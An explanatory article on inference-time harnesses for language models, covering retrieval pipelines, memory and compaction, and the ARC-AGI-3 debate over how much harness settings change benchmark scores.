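# Inference-time harnesses for language models: what they add and why their gains stay outside the model

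## What a harness is and what it leaves unchanged

An inference-time harness is a program that calls a language model many times during one task and selects what the model reads each time. "Inference time" is when people use a finished model, rather than when its developers train it. Claude Code and Codex, the coding assistants of Anthropic and OpenAI, are harnesses. They are ordinary software that gives a model files, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results to it. A harness can make a large difference. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists a case in which GPT-6 Astra, guided by an expert, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry. Pharos, a harness built around the same model, found one in 20 hours without human guidance. The trained network was the same both times, which raises the questions of where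 the improvement is located and whether any of it remains without the harness.

### A single call

The model is a network with a fixed set of numbers, called its weights. Each request to the model, or *call*, starts with a text called the *context*. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network uses the tokens and its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. It then returns the finished text to whoever made the call.

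Calling a model does not change its weights, and the next call starts from whatever text it receives. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that a model on its own has "no memory between calls, and no loop". Chatbots appear to remember a conversation only because a program stores the earlier messages and sends them all again with each new one. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) counts that loop as a harness that every reader has already used. A model also cannot run code or look up today's news by itself. It can write a command, but another program has to execute it.

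### The program around the calls

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as "a stateful program that wraps a language model" and determines what the model sees at each step. "Stateful" means that the program keeps information, called its *state*, between calls. The state can include notes, the history so far, candidate answers and perhaps a queue of untried ideas.

In each cycle of a run, the harness builds a context from the task and its current state, calls the model, and uses the reply to update the state. The update may only append the reply to a log, or it may involve running a command or fetching a document. If a stopping rule holds, the harness reads the answer from the state. Otherwise it starts another cycle. The *trace* is the full record of calls, replies and harness actions in one run.

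Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, give the same cycle as a formula, which comes to three rules when written out step by step:

$$c_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_{t-1}, x), \qquad s_t = \tau(s_{t-1}, c_t), \qquad y = \pi(s_T)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the final answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. At call $t$ the model returns the text $c_t$. The sign $\sim$ means that this text is drawn at random from $p_\theta$, the model's distribution over replies given the task and the state $s_{t-1}$ left by the previous step. The transition $\tau$ is deterministic code that turns the old state and the new text into the next state, $s_t$. After at most $T$ calls, the read-out $\pi$ extracts the answer from the last state. All the randomness in a run therefore comes from the calls. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of one particular run, and adding up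 the probabilities of all runs that end in $y$ gives the probability that the system answers $y$.

One of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues test has only two calls. The first prompts the model for a plan, $c_1$, which the transition stores in the state. The second gives the model the problem and the plan, and the model writes a full derivation, $c_2$. The read-out then extracts the final answer from $c_2$. With this harness, the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 25.64% to 43.47% on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

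The weights $\theta$ occur only in the first of the three rules. Everything else is code that a programmer can read and change, and changing it shifts the distribution over answers while $\theta$ stays as it was. (The formula is an idealization. A live web search may return different pages tomorrow, so a harness with such a tool has a deterministic transition only if one writes the tool's replies into the formula as a further random quantity.)

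*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) assumes less structure. It defines a harness $\mathcal{A}$ as any algorithm that can call a model $M$ as an oracle, meaning that it can send $M$ a query and read the reply without looking inside $M$. The combined system is written $\mathcal{A}[M]$. The paper calls $M$ the "base model", which in this literature often means the model inside the harness, however much training it has already had. Some of that training may even have involved a harness. Trivedy notes that the developers of Claude Code and Codex train their models with the harness in the loop.

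### Evaluation harnesses and other neighbours

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word "harness" from armour to the straps that tie a draught horse to its cart, then to the software "test harness", which runs a piece of code under controlled conditions, and then to the *evaluation harness*, which runs a model through a benchmark and totals the scores. This last sense is the most easily confused with the inference-time harness. Macedo distinguishes the two by their loops. An evaluation harness loops over tasks and collects a score for each, while an inference-time harness loops within one task and uses the last result to choose the next step. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, comes with an evaluation harness that applies a proposed fix and runs the project's tests. SWE-agent is an inference-time harness for producing such fixes.

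Evaluation harnesses and agent harnesses overlap. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts providing instructions and tools as part of the evaluation harness's job, which already shapes what the model reads. A test suite can also belong to either harness. It only grades if it runs after the last model call, but if it runs between calls and its error messages go back to the model, it becomes part of the system under test and can raise the score. Anthropic concludes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model together.

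Writers also disagree about how much a program must do to count as a harness. Macedo requires a loop that responds to observations, tools that can alter an outside environment, selection of context by content, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The plan-and-solve program above would not qualify, since it has two fixed steps and no tools. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (2026) excludes a web page that only forwards text to a model. Trivedy's definition is broader and includes even the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes, whereas Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The wide sense is more useful for asking what a model keeps, because that question arises whether the program removed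 is a two-call program or a full coding agent. In that sense, "scaffold" and "harness" mean the same thing.

### From ReAct to "agent = model + harness"

Harnesses existed several years before they had that name. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put Google's PaLM-540B into a loop in which it wrote a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, and then read what the search returned. The model was frozen, meaning its weights stayed fixed, and a few worked examples in the prompt showed it the format. The results show that a loop does not guarantee a gain and that a good deal depends on its details. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, the loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning in text without searches. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, the loop scored 27.4%, against 29.4% without searches. The best HotpotQA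 score, 35.1%, came from adding a rule that if the loop ran out of steps without an answer, the program took a majority vote among 21 separately reasoned answers.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) studied those details in *SWE-agent*. They replaced the ordinary command line with a small set of commands for viewing, searching and editing files, and stressed that this improved results without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks this way, compared with 1.31% when it had one attempt at a fix, working from files selected by a keyword search.

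The vocabulary settled quickly in early 2026. On 5 February the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), described a habit of responding to every mistake by an agent with a change to its surroundings, so that the same mistake could not happen again. He called this "harness engineering" and was unsure whether an accepted term existed. Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), about a software product whose every line of code came from Codex, although the word "harness" appears only once in the article's body. Later that month Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quoted an OpenAI engineer's formula, "Model + Harness = the Agent", and in March Trivedy wrote the version that others copied: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." By October the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave the equation as a definition.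 Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, see a steady movement outward in these years, with developers looking for ability first in the weights, then in the prompt, and then in the software around both.

### Scores with and without the harness

If an agent is a model plus a harness, its score depends on both. To discuss them separately, let $S(M, H)$ be the score of model $M$ inside harness $H$, and let $S(M, \text{none})$ be the model's *standalone score*, measured in a stated minimal setup. The *harness gain* is $S(M, H) - S(M, \text{none})$, with the weights unchanged.

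In an invented example, a model solves 40 of 100 problems alone and 60 inside a harness, so the harness gain is 20 points. A *removal test* means testing the model again without the harness. The score returns to 40, apart from chance variation, because the model hasn't changed. A removal test can also take away a single part of the harness. If the score drops from 60 to 52 without the answer-checking step, then 8 of the 20 points depended on that step, given that the rest of the harness was in place.

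Suppose next that a developer trains the model on traces of its own harness runs, and that the trained version $M'$ solves 55 problems alone. It has gained 15 points out of a possible 20. The *retained share* is this fraction:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{S(M', \text{none}) - S(M, \text{none})}{S(M, H) - S(M, \text{none})} = \frac{55 - 40}{60 - 40} = 0.75$$

The share can exceed 1 if the trained model outperforms the system it learned from, and it can fall below 0 if the training makes the model worse. When the harness gain is only a point or two, the share is mostly noise. Some of the 15 points may also come from practice on similar problems rather than from the harness's procedure, and the share does not separate the two.

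### "No harness" is never quite nothing

All of these quantities depend on the standalone score, which is less reliable than it looks because measuring it still requires a harness. With $T = 1$ in the formula of Zhao and colleagues, the harness still has an initial state, which supplies the prompt around the task, and a read-out, which looks for the answer where the prompt asked for it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call as a degenerate case of an agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the sampling temperature (how much the choice of each token may depart from the most likely one) and the token limit as parts of the harness, and every test needs such settings. Lee and colleagues list plain prompting with no examples as one of the harnesses in their comparison.

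The choice of baseline moves the gain a long way. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo in several setups on the same 300 SWE-bench tasks, where SWE-agent solved 18.00%:

| Baseline for GPT-4 Turbo | Baseline score | Gain from SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with files from a keyword search | 2.67% | 15.3 points |
| Ordinary command line, no worked example in the prompt | 7.33% | 10.7 points |
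| Ordinary command line, with a worked example | 11.00% | 7.0 points |

The SWE-agent paper reports a 6.7-fold improvement over the keyword search, a gain of 10.7 points over the command line without a worked example, and a relative gain of 64% over the command line with one. SWE-agent's own prompt included a worked example, so the 10.7-point comparison is not quite even. Without the example, SWE-agent scores 16.3% and the command line 7.33%, a gain of about 9 points. All three baselines also include a harness, since the command-line agent runs in a loop and the keyword search selects what the model reads.

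The problem persists in Liu's comparisons of current models. One entry in the column headed "Model alone" is GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, which is a harness. In another row, the model alone is GPT-5.5 Pro, while the model inside the harness is GPT-5.5. Such comparisons can still help a mathematician choose a system, but they do not measure a harness gain in the strict sense. Measuring that gain requires the same weights on both sides and a description of the smaller setup: its prompt, answer format, token limit, and any tools or examples.

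The central claim about harnesses is that they improve the system without improving the model. On one reading this is trivially true, because nobody has trained anything and the weights are unchanged after the run. Two other readings could be false. One is that a harness does more than bring out ability the model already had, so no single well-prompted call would match it. The other is that even deliberate training on the traces cannot transfer the whole gain to a model of the same size. Experiments by Gai and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues point in opposite directions on this second reading.

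## Retrieval: choosing what the model reads

Retrieval is the part of a harness that searches a store of documents or past cases and copies the best matches into the context. Developers usually call this setup retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A plain call draws its answer from $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, while a call with retrieval draws it from $p_\theta(y \mid x, R(x))$, where $R(x)$ is the retrieved text. The weights $\theta$ are the same in both, so any gain has to come from $R(x)$. Zhou and colleagues compare retrieval to a shopping list, which turns recall into recognition. The model no longer has to produce a fact from its weights and only has to pick it out of the text in its context.

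### From a question to a context

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that much of the technology used for retrieval comes from classical information retrieval, a field much older than language models. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a typical retrieval system with 500 questions about the files of an invented company, which included 511,959 wiki pages, e-mails, tickets and other documents.

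Before any question arrives, a program cuts the documents into chunks (1,200 tokens each in this study, with an overlap of 100) and builds an index. A lexical index records which words occur in which chunk. A ranking formula such as BM25 then scores every chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length. A dense index uses vectors instead. A small network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question, and the program ranks the chunks by cosine similarity,

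$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the question's vector $q$ and the chunk's vector $d$ point the same way. With either index, the program pastes the top few chunks (here five) above the question, tells the model to answer only from them, and makes one call.

Neither ranking checks whether a chunk answers the question. A chunk can share the question's words, or be close to it in meaning, and still give last year's date. Wang and colleagues made sure the store contained 326 such misleading chunks. On the full store, BM25 scored 50.5 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness, and dense retrieval scored 29.9. The questions contained exact names, which favours word matching, so dense retrieval could well score higher than BM25 in a store where questions and answers use different vocabulary.

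### Fixed pipelines and searches by the model

The pipeline above searches once, with the question as the user typed it, but developers can add more fixed steps. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with a router that skips the search when a question doesn't need one. A rewriter then has a model invent a short answer and searches with that, because an invented answer resembles the target passage more than a question does. Finally, a reranker, which is a slower network, re-sorts the top 20 results. Developers can instead give the model a search tool and let it decide whether to search, for what, and how often.

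Neither design did better in every test. The study measured ranking quality by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. In the query rewriting test, model-driven search averaged 55.6 and the fixed rewriter 52.8. In the test of refining the results, the fixed pipeline with rewriting and reranking scored 49.5, the plain pipeline 45.5, and the model-driven design 43.9. The model searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half the documents it retrieved then were ones it already had. The model-driven design also used 3.3 times as many input tokens on average.

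More persistent models gain more from directing their own searches. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) found that model-driven search with Claude Opus 4.5 beat a single search by 8.7 points of NDCG@10 on average, using the same embedding models. On one of the two benchmarks, Opus made 9.2 searches per question, against 2.4 for the weaker gpt-oss-120b. But across the two models, model-driven search took 107 seconds per question, compared with 0.67 for a single search, and used about 764,000 input tokens.

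Wang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They used Qwen3.6-27B throughout and tested the same 150 questions at two store sizes. The last two columns are for the larger store.

| Retrieval method | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Found a relevant document | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6% | about 5,800 |
| Model browses the raw files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
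| Model issues BM25 searches | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

The harness forced the model's first BM25 search to use the original question, so the model started from the same five chunks as the one-search pipeline. The further 14.6 points therefore came from the subsequent loop, where the model could reword its search or open a source document. Browsing did badly on the large store because the model could only list folders, match exact strings and open files one at a time. When the model found a relevant document this way, it answered better than the one-search pipeline (85.9 against 73.8), but it usually found none. At this scale, letting the model choose its searches helped only when the search tool could rank the whole store.

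### The draft-verify harness

In the examples so far the store holds documents. It can also hold solved cases, and then the retrieved text comes with answers attached. Lee and colleagues had Claude Code write and test harnesses automatically, and one of its inventions was a two-call program for classification called draft-verify. Zhao and colleagues used it with Qwen3-8B. For each new case it works as follows:

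1. An embedding model turns the case into a vector, and the harness retrieves the 5 most similar past cases with their correct labels.
2. The model reads the new case and these 5, and drafts a label.
3. The harness searches the store again, this time using the draft. It retrieves 5 similar cases with the same label, called confirmers, and 5 with different labels, called challengers.
4. The model reads the case, its draft and the 10 retrieved cases, and keeps or changes the label.

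The store, or memory bank, starts empty and fills during the test as earlier test cases are added with their correct labels. Until it holds ten cases, the harness skips these steps and makes one direct call to the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the harness on two tasks. In LawBench, the model reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and names the charges from 215 possibilities. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra charges, rose from 55.29 without the harness to 60.22 with it. In the USPTO task, the model assigns a chemical reaction from a patent to one of ten types, and accuracy rose from 30.07% to 79.02%.

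### Why one gain is ten times the other

Part of the explanation is that the model could do little with reaction types on its own. The most common type, heteroatom alkylation and arylation, makes up 30.3% of the USPTO-50k data according to *ConfRetro* (2025), and 1,516 of the 4,930 reactions (30.8%) in the evaluation set of *RetroGEF* (2026). A program that always gave this answer would score about 30%, the same as Qwen3-8B alone. This doesn't prove that the model answered that way, but its score isn't evidence that it could sort reactions into the ten types.

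By the thousandth reaction, the harness can draw on a memory bank of correct answers to the previous 999, while the model alone has none. The bank doesn't contain a reaction's own label when the model classifies it, so this isn't cheating, and the setup is realistic for an office that learns the right answer after each case. But the comparison isn't a fair measure of reasoning, because only the harness has access to answers to similar questions. If similar reactions tend to be of the same type, the model can often get the label right by copying it from a similar reaction in the bank.

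In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how far copying labels from retrieved examples could account for the gains from retrieval in classifying political texts. They replaced the language model with a simple program that chose the most common label among the nearest labelled examples. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, this vote recovered 74–93% of the improvement. When they kept the retrieved texts but swapped the labels, the language model's predictions shifted towards the new labels. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons, so the benefit came from the neighbours' labels and not just from having worked examples in the prompt.

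Zhao and colleagues report no such vote for USPTO, so we can't tell exactly how many of the 49 points come from copying, though most probably do. The rest could come from the model's judgement about which neighbours to trust, or from the second call, whose contribution the published scores do not isolate.

The same procedure gains much less where neighbours reveal less about the answer. Lee and colleagues tested it with GPT-OSS-120B on USPTO, where the task was to predict the starting materials of a reaction from 180 possible classes. Draft-verify scored 18%, against 12% for the model alone. On LawBench it scored 17% against 7%. Another harness from the same automatic search made better use of the bank, reaching 45% on LawBench. It listed every known label with a relevant example of each, which put about eight times as much text into the context.

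Lee and colleagues also tried retrieval on olympiad mathematics, with a store of more than 500,000 solved problems. A model can read similar proofs from the store, but should not find the answer itself there, because duplicates were removed. The best retrieval harness raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Cruder retrieval sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 28.8% to 24.5% when given a single example from a dense index.

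### How retrieval fails

Similar cases can carry the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues trace a LawBench case in which two men fought with a third, who died hours later of a heart attack that the fight had triggered. The correct charge is negligent homicide. All five nearest cases were ordinary fights with the label "intentional injury", and the model drafted that. The challengers should have been the safeguard, but the nearest cases with other labels concerned trespass, rape, murder, theft and drug trafficking, none of which pointed to negligence. The model kept its draft and scored zero. Without the harness, the same model named both intentional injury and negligent homicide. (It was a version already trained on draft-verify runs, so the untrained model might have behaved differently.)

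*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) measured how much bad neighbours harm decision models, which are classifiers that assign a probability to every answer on a given list. When 30% of the labels in the example store were wrong in plausible ways, a decision model called Jev lost 7.0 points and six others lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. The six models lost a further 2.8 to 10.1 points when the wrong labels all named the same rival option. The homicide case was similar, because its stored labels, though correct, all pointed to one wrong answer. Jev also lost 13.1 points less when examples were deleted than when they were mislabelled.

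Retrieval still often misses the relevant documents. In Wang and colleagues' large store, one BM25 search returned no relevant document for 28.4% of the questions, and repeated searches by the model found none for 22%. The store contained the relevant documents at every size, but other documents outranked them as it grew. A model with nothing relevant to read should decline to answer. Wang and colleagues found that the one-search pipelines mostly did, but a model could give an unsupported answer after a long search.

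Retrieving more text makes it more likely that the evidence is somewhere in the context, but the model may fail to use it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents never mention. *ATLAS* (2026), which tested 26 models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found that most models' performance declined steadily from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that length, some declined sharply and others held up. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev were all least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the context.

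Length may not be the main culprit. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from the way the network divides its attention over the text. If the evidence has the relevance score $s$ inside the network, and the other pieces of text have the scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$, then the evidence receives the share

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \cdots}$$

of the attention. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, whereas a single rival that scores as high as the evidence cuts its share to a half, and four such rivals cut it to a fifth. The experiment hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 96–100% of the time. With filler made of similar sentences, it managed 11–21%.

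Most of that loss came from contexts that gave the river a second code. Nothing in those contexts showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The result is therefore better evidence about contradictory contexts than about poor reading, and it comes from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. It still matters for retrieval because similarity search tends to fetch passages that contradict each other, such as outdated and current versions of the same document, which look much alike.

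### When the store is gone

Without the memory bank, Qwen3-8B returns to its standalone scores. It may have read thousands of labelled reactions during the test, but each was in its context for only a call or two. The harness also starts every run without retrieval, making single direct calls until the first ten cases are in. During those calls the model has only what it learned in training, which is a fair amount for Chinese criminal law and apparently very little for the ten reaction types. For the company that Wang and colleagues invented, it should be almost nothing, since the company's facts exist only in the files.

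Zhao and colleagues accept this limit even for their own method, which trains a model on draft-verify runs. They argue that a model can learn to compare a case with precedents, but not the contents of a bank it can no longer consult. The bank can still help when the model is replaced. The solved problems that Lee and colleagues collected raised the scores of five different models, including four that were not used to design the retrieval program.

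## State: what is kept from one call to the next

A long run produces text, such as records of moves tried and plans dropped. The next call can use that text only if the harness puts it into the context or gives the model a way to fetch it. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, call the text the model reads during a call its *accessed* context, and the stored text it could reach with a tool its *accessible* context. In their harness, the accessed context holds at most about a million tokens, while the accessible context can exceed ten million. Storing less makes the store easier to search, but it may discard a detail that turns out to matter only many steps later.

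### Keeping the whole history, or only the end of it

The simplest method is to send the whole history with every call, as chatbots do in short conversations. Nothing is missing at first, but the history grows with every step and the model reads all of it each time. If each step adds $n$ tokens, a run of $T$ calls reads

$$n + 2n + \dots + Tn = \frac{n\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with undisclosed rules, shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells. With one token per cell, each move adds 4,096 tokens. After 500 moves the history is about 2 million tokens long, which is too much for a window of one million, and the run has read about 513 million. Providers charge less for text that a model has already processed (a tenth of the usual price in the runs of Fox and colleagues), but the discount doesn't make the context any shorter. Accuracy can also fall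 well before the window is full, as it did in the long-document tests.

Rolling truncation keeps the context under a limit by deleting the oldest messages. It ignores their content, so it may delete the move that revealed what a switch does and keep fifty moves of walking into walls. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness with a limit of 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 grids. Truncation also leaves the context nearly full for much of a run, which OpenAI notes can slightly impair performance.

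### Summaries, notes and files

When the history reaches a threshold length, compaction replaces old text with a summary, and the system continues from the shorter version. Any detail the summary omits is lost unless the harness has stored the original elsewhere. Fox and colleagues measured this loss with an ordinary coding agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agent normally compacts at 244,000 tokens. As they lowered the threshold towards 64,000, making compaction more frequent, the score fell at every step. In a simpler harness with another model, Kimi K3, lowering the threshold from a million tokens to 100,000 reduced the score by more than five points. They ran most of these settings only once, and scores vary a good deal from run to run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

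A harness can also carry forward notes that the model writes as it works, which lets the model choose what to keep. Notes are short and can be precise, but they contain only what seemed important at the time. A wrong note can also mislead every later call, because the observations that would contradict it may no longer be in the context.

Files remain when the context is reset. The system Frieder (2026) built for the ARC-AGI-3 competition, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, uses them to store confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The model was not trained on the test games, so anything it learned about a game was in its context or its files. A file keeps its text intact, but the text has no effect until a call opens the file.

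PRO-LONG, the harness of Fox and colleagues, uses the file method without deleting anything. After every action, the program appends a brief version of the plan, the action and the resulting board to a log. The log can reach 320,000 lines, and the model searches it with code. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log, while the same coding agent scored 24.0% without it. Lowering the compaction threshold to 64,000 tokens did not hurt performance with the log, presumably because the model could look up anything missing from a summary.

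The search tools mattered as much as the log. When the model could only open and read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent without a log. Text search raised the score to 27.2% and Python raised it to 38.3%, with the last few points coming from tools for writing files. (Python also lets the model calculate with the current board, so not all of its 11 points come from searching the log.)

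Another test deleted all the agent's own files after every call. This lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9% for the agent without a log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% for the agent with one. The files had partly made up for the missing log. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs. But in m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

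### Private reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and their providers usually hide it. A harness that stores only the visible replies therefore loses most of that reasoning. For example, it may keep the move "left" and a brief comment but lose the three explanations that the model considered and rejected before choosing that move, so the model has to work them out again on the next call.

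With *retained reasoning*, the provider's software puts the model's earlier private reasoning back into the context. In OpenAI's interface, the harness only has to send the identifier of the previous response. The people running the test still can't read the reasoning, so their trace of the run has gaps. The reasoning also takes up space in the context window, so a long run still needs compaction or some other way to stay within the limit.

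### ARC-AGI-3 and its minimal harness

In 2026, there was a public dispute over how much these choices matter. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that makes tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test consists of 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" (ARC Prize sends them to model providers' servers for testing but does not publish them), and 55 are reserved for its competition. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of ten human testers solved it completely on first sight.

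The score depends on the number of actions. If a human baseline player needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model receives

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. Forgetting can be expensive, however, because a model that has lost track of a rule may spend moves on discovering it again.

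The official harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Among leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.50%.

ARC Prize kept its test setup minimal because a harness can contain much of its builder's knowledge, and the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the builder's. To illustrate the danger, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

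### The Duke University harness

The foundation also had evidence from less extreme harnesses. It hired researchers who saw only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) while building them, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize later compared the Duke harness to a competition entry in which a model plays by writing and running Python.

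The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from such harnesses on games their builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* accordingly described the 97.1% as coming from a known game and the 0% from an unfamiliar one. But TR87 is not among the three games the paper says the harness builders targeted, so unless they knew it in some other way, the 97.1% also came from an unfamiliar game. The two results show that the same harness can be decisive in one game and useless in another, but they are weak evidence that familiarity made the difference. The paper's other inference, that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, is much better supported, since the same weights evidently did both when they scored 97.1% through the same interface.

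A model later made progress on BP35 as well. Fox and colleagues, also at Duke, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in PRO-LONG on all 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game. They report an average score of 97.4%, counting the better result where they ran a game twice. A zero on any game would have limited the average to 96%, so the model must have made real progress on BP35, which cost $298 to run. The model, the harness and the number of allowed actions had all changed since the March test, and any of them could explain the improvement.

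### OpenAI changes two settings

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own examination of the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at these games. OpenAI's researchers read the logs and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It kept the past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans that had led to them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

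OpenAI rebuilt the harness with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The token saving makes sense, because the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. Both runs used the same model and games, and the new settings contain no advice about playing them. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so the contribution of each setting is unknown.

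Many accounts of this result use a different baseline. For instance, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3%, which comes from the public games, with an official score of 7.8% from the semi-private games. This makes a threefold improvement look almost fivefold. The headline has the same problem, because the 30.2% the article quotes for Claude Opus 5 is also an official score.

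There is also no reliable way to convert scores on one set into scores on the other. In April 2026 the *ARC-AGI-3* paper called the public set "materially easier" than the private one, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8%. But by November, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* said that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any of the provider's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

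### Two official conditions

ARC Prize put this into practice in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The *Standard* harness has the same minimal interface for every provider and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* preserves the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand US dollars:

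| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points | $38,000 | $21,000 |
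| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points lower without the provider's context management. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

Strangely, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Part of this may be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. Another plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness can carry forward to the next call. At low effort, that thinking may move into the private reasoning and be lost between calls.

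The bottom row also complicates the usual explanation of the Provider Adapter's advantage. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the 61.5-point gap between the two harnesses must come from compaction and other differences in how they keep the history.

A model can record a lot of information in visible text, as Astra's notes show. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. Other entries list the coordinates of controls or a sequence of planned changes. Even with notes this good, Astra scored well below its result in the Provider Adapter.

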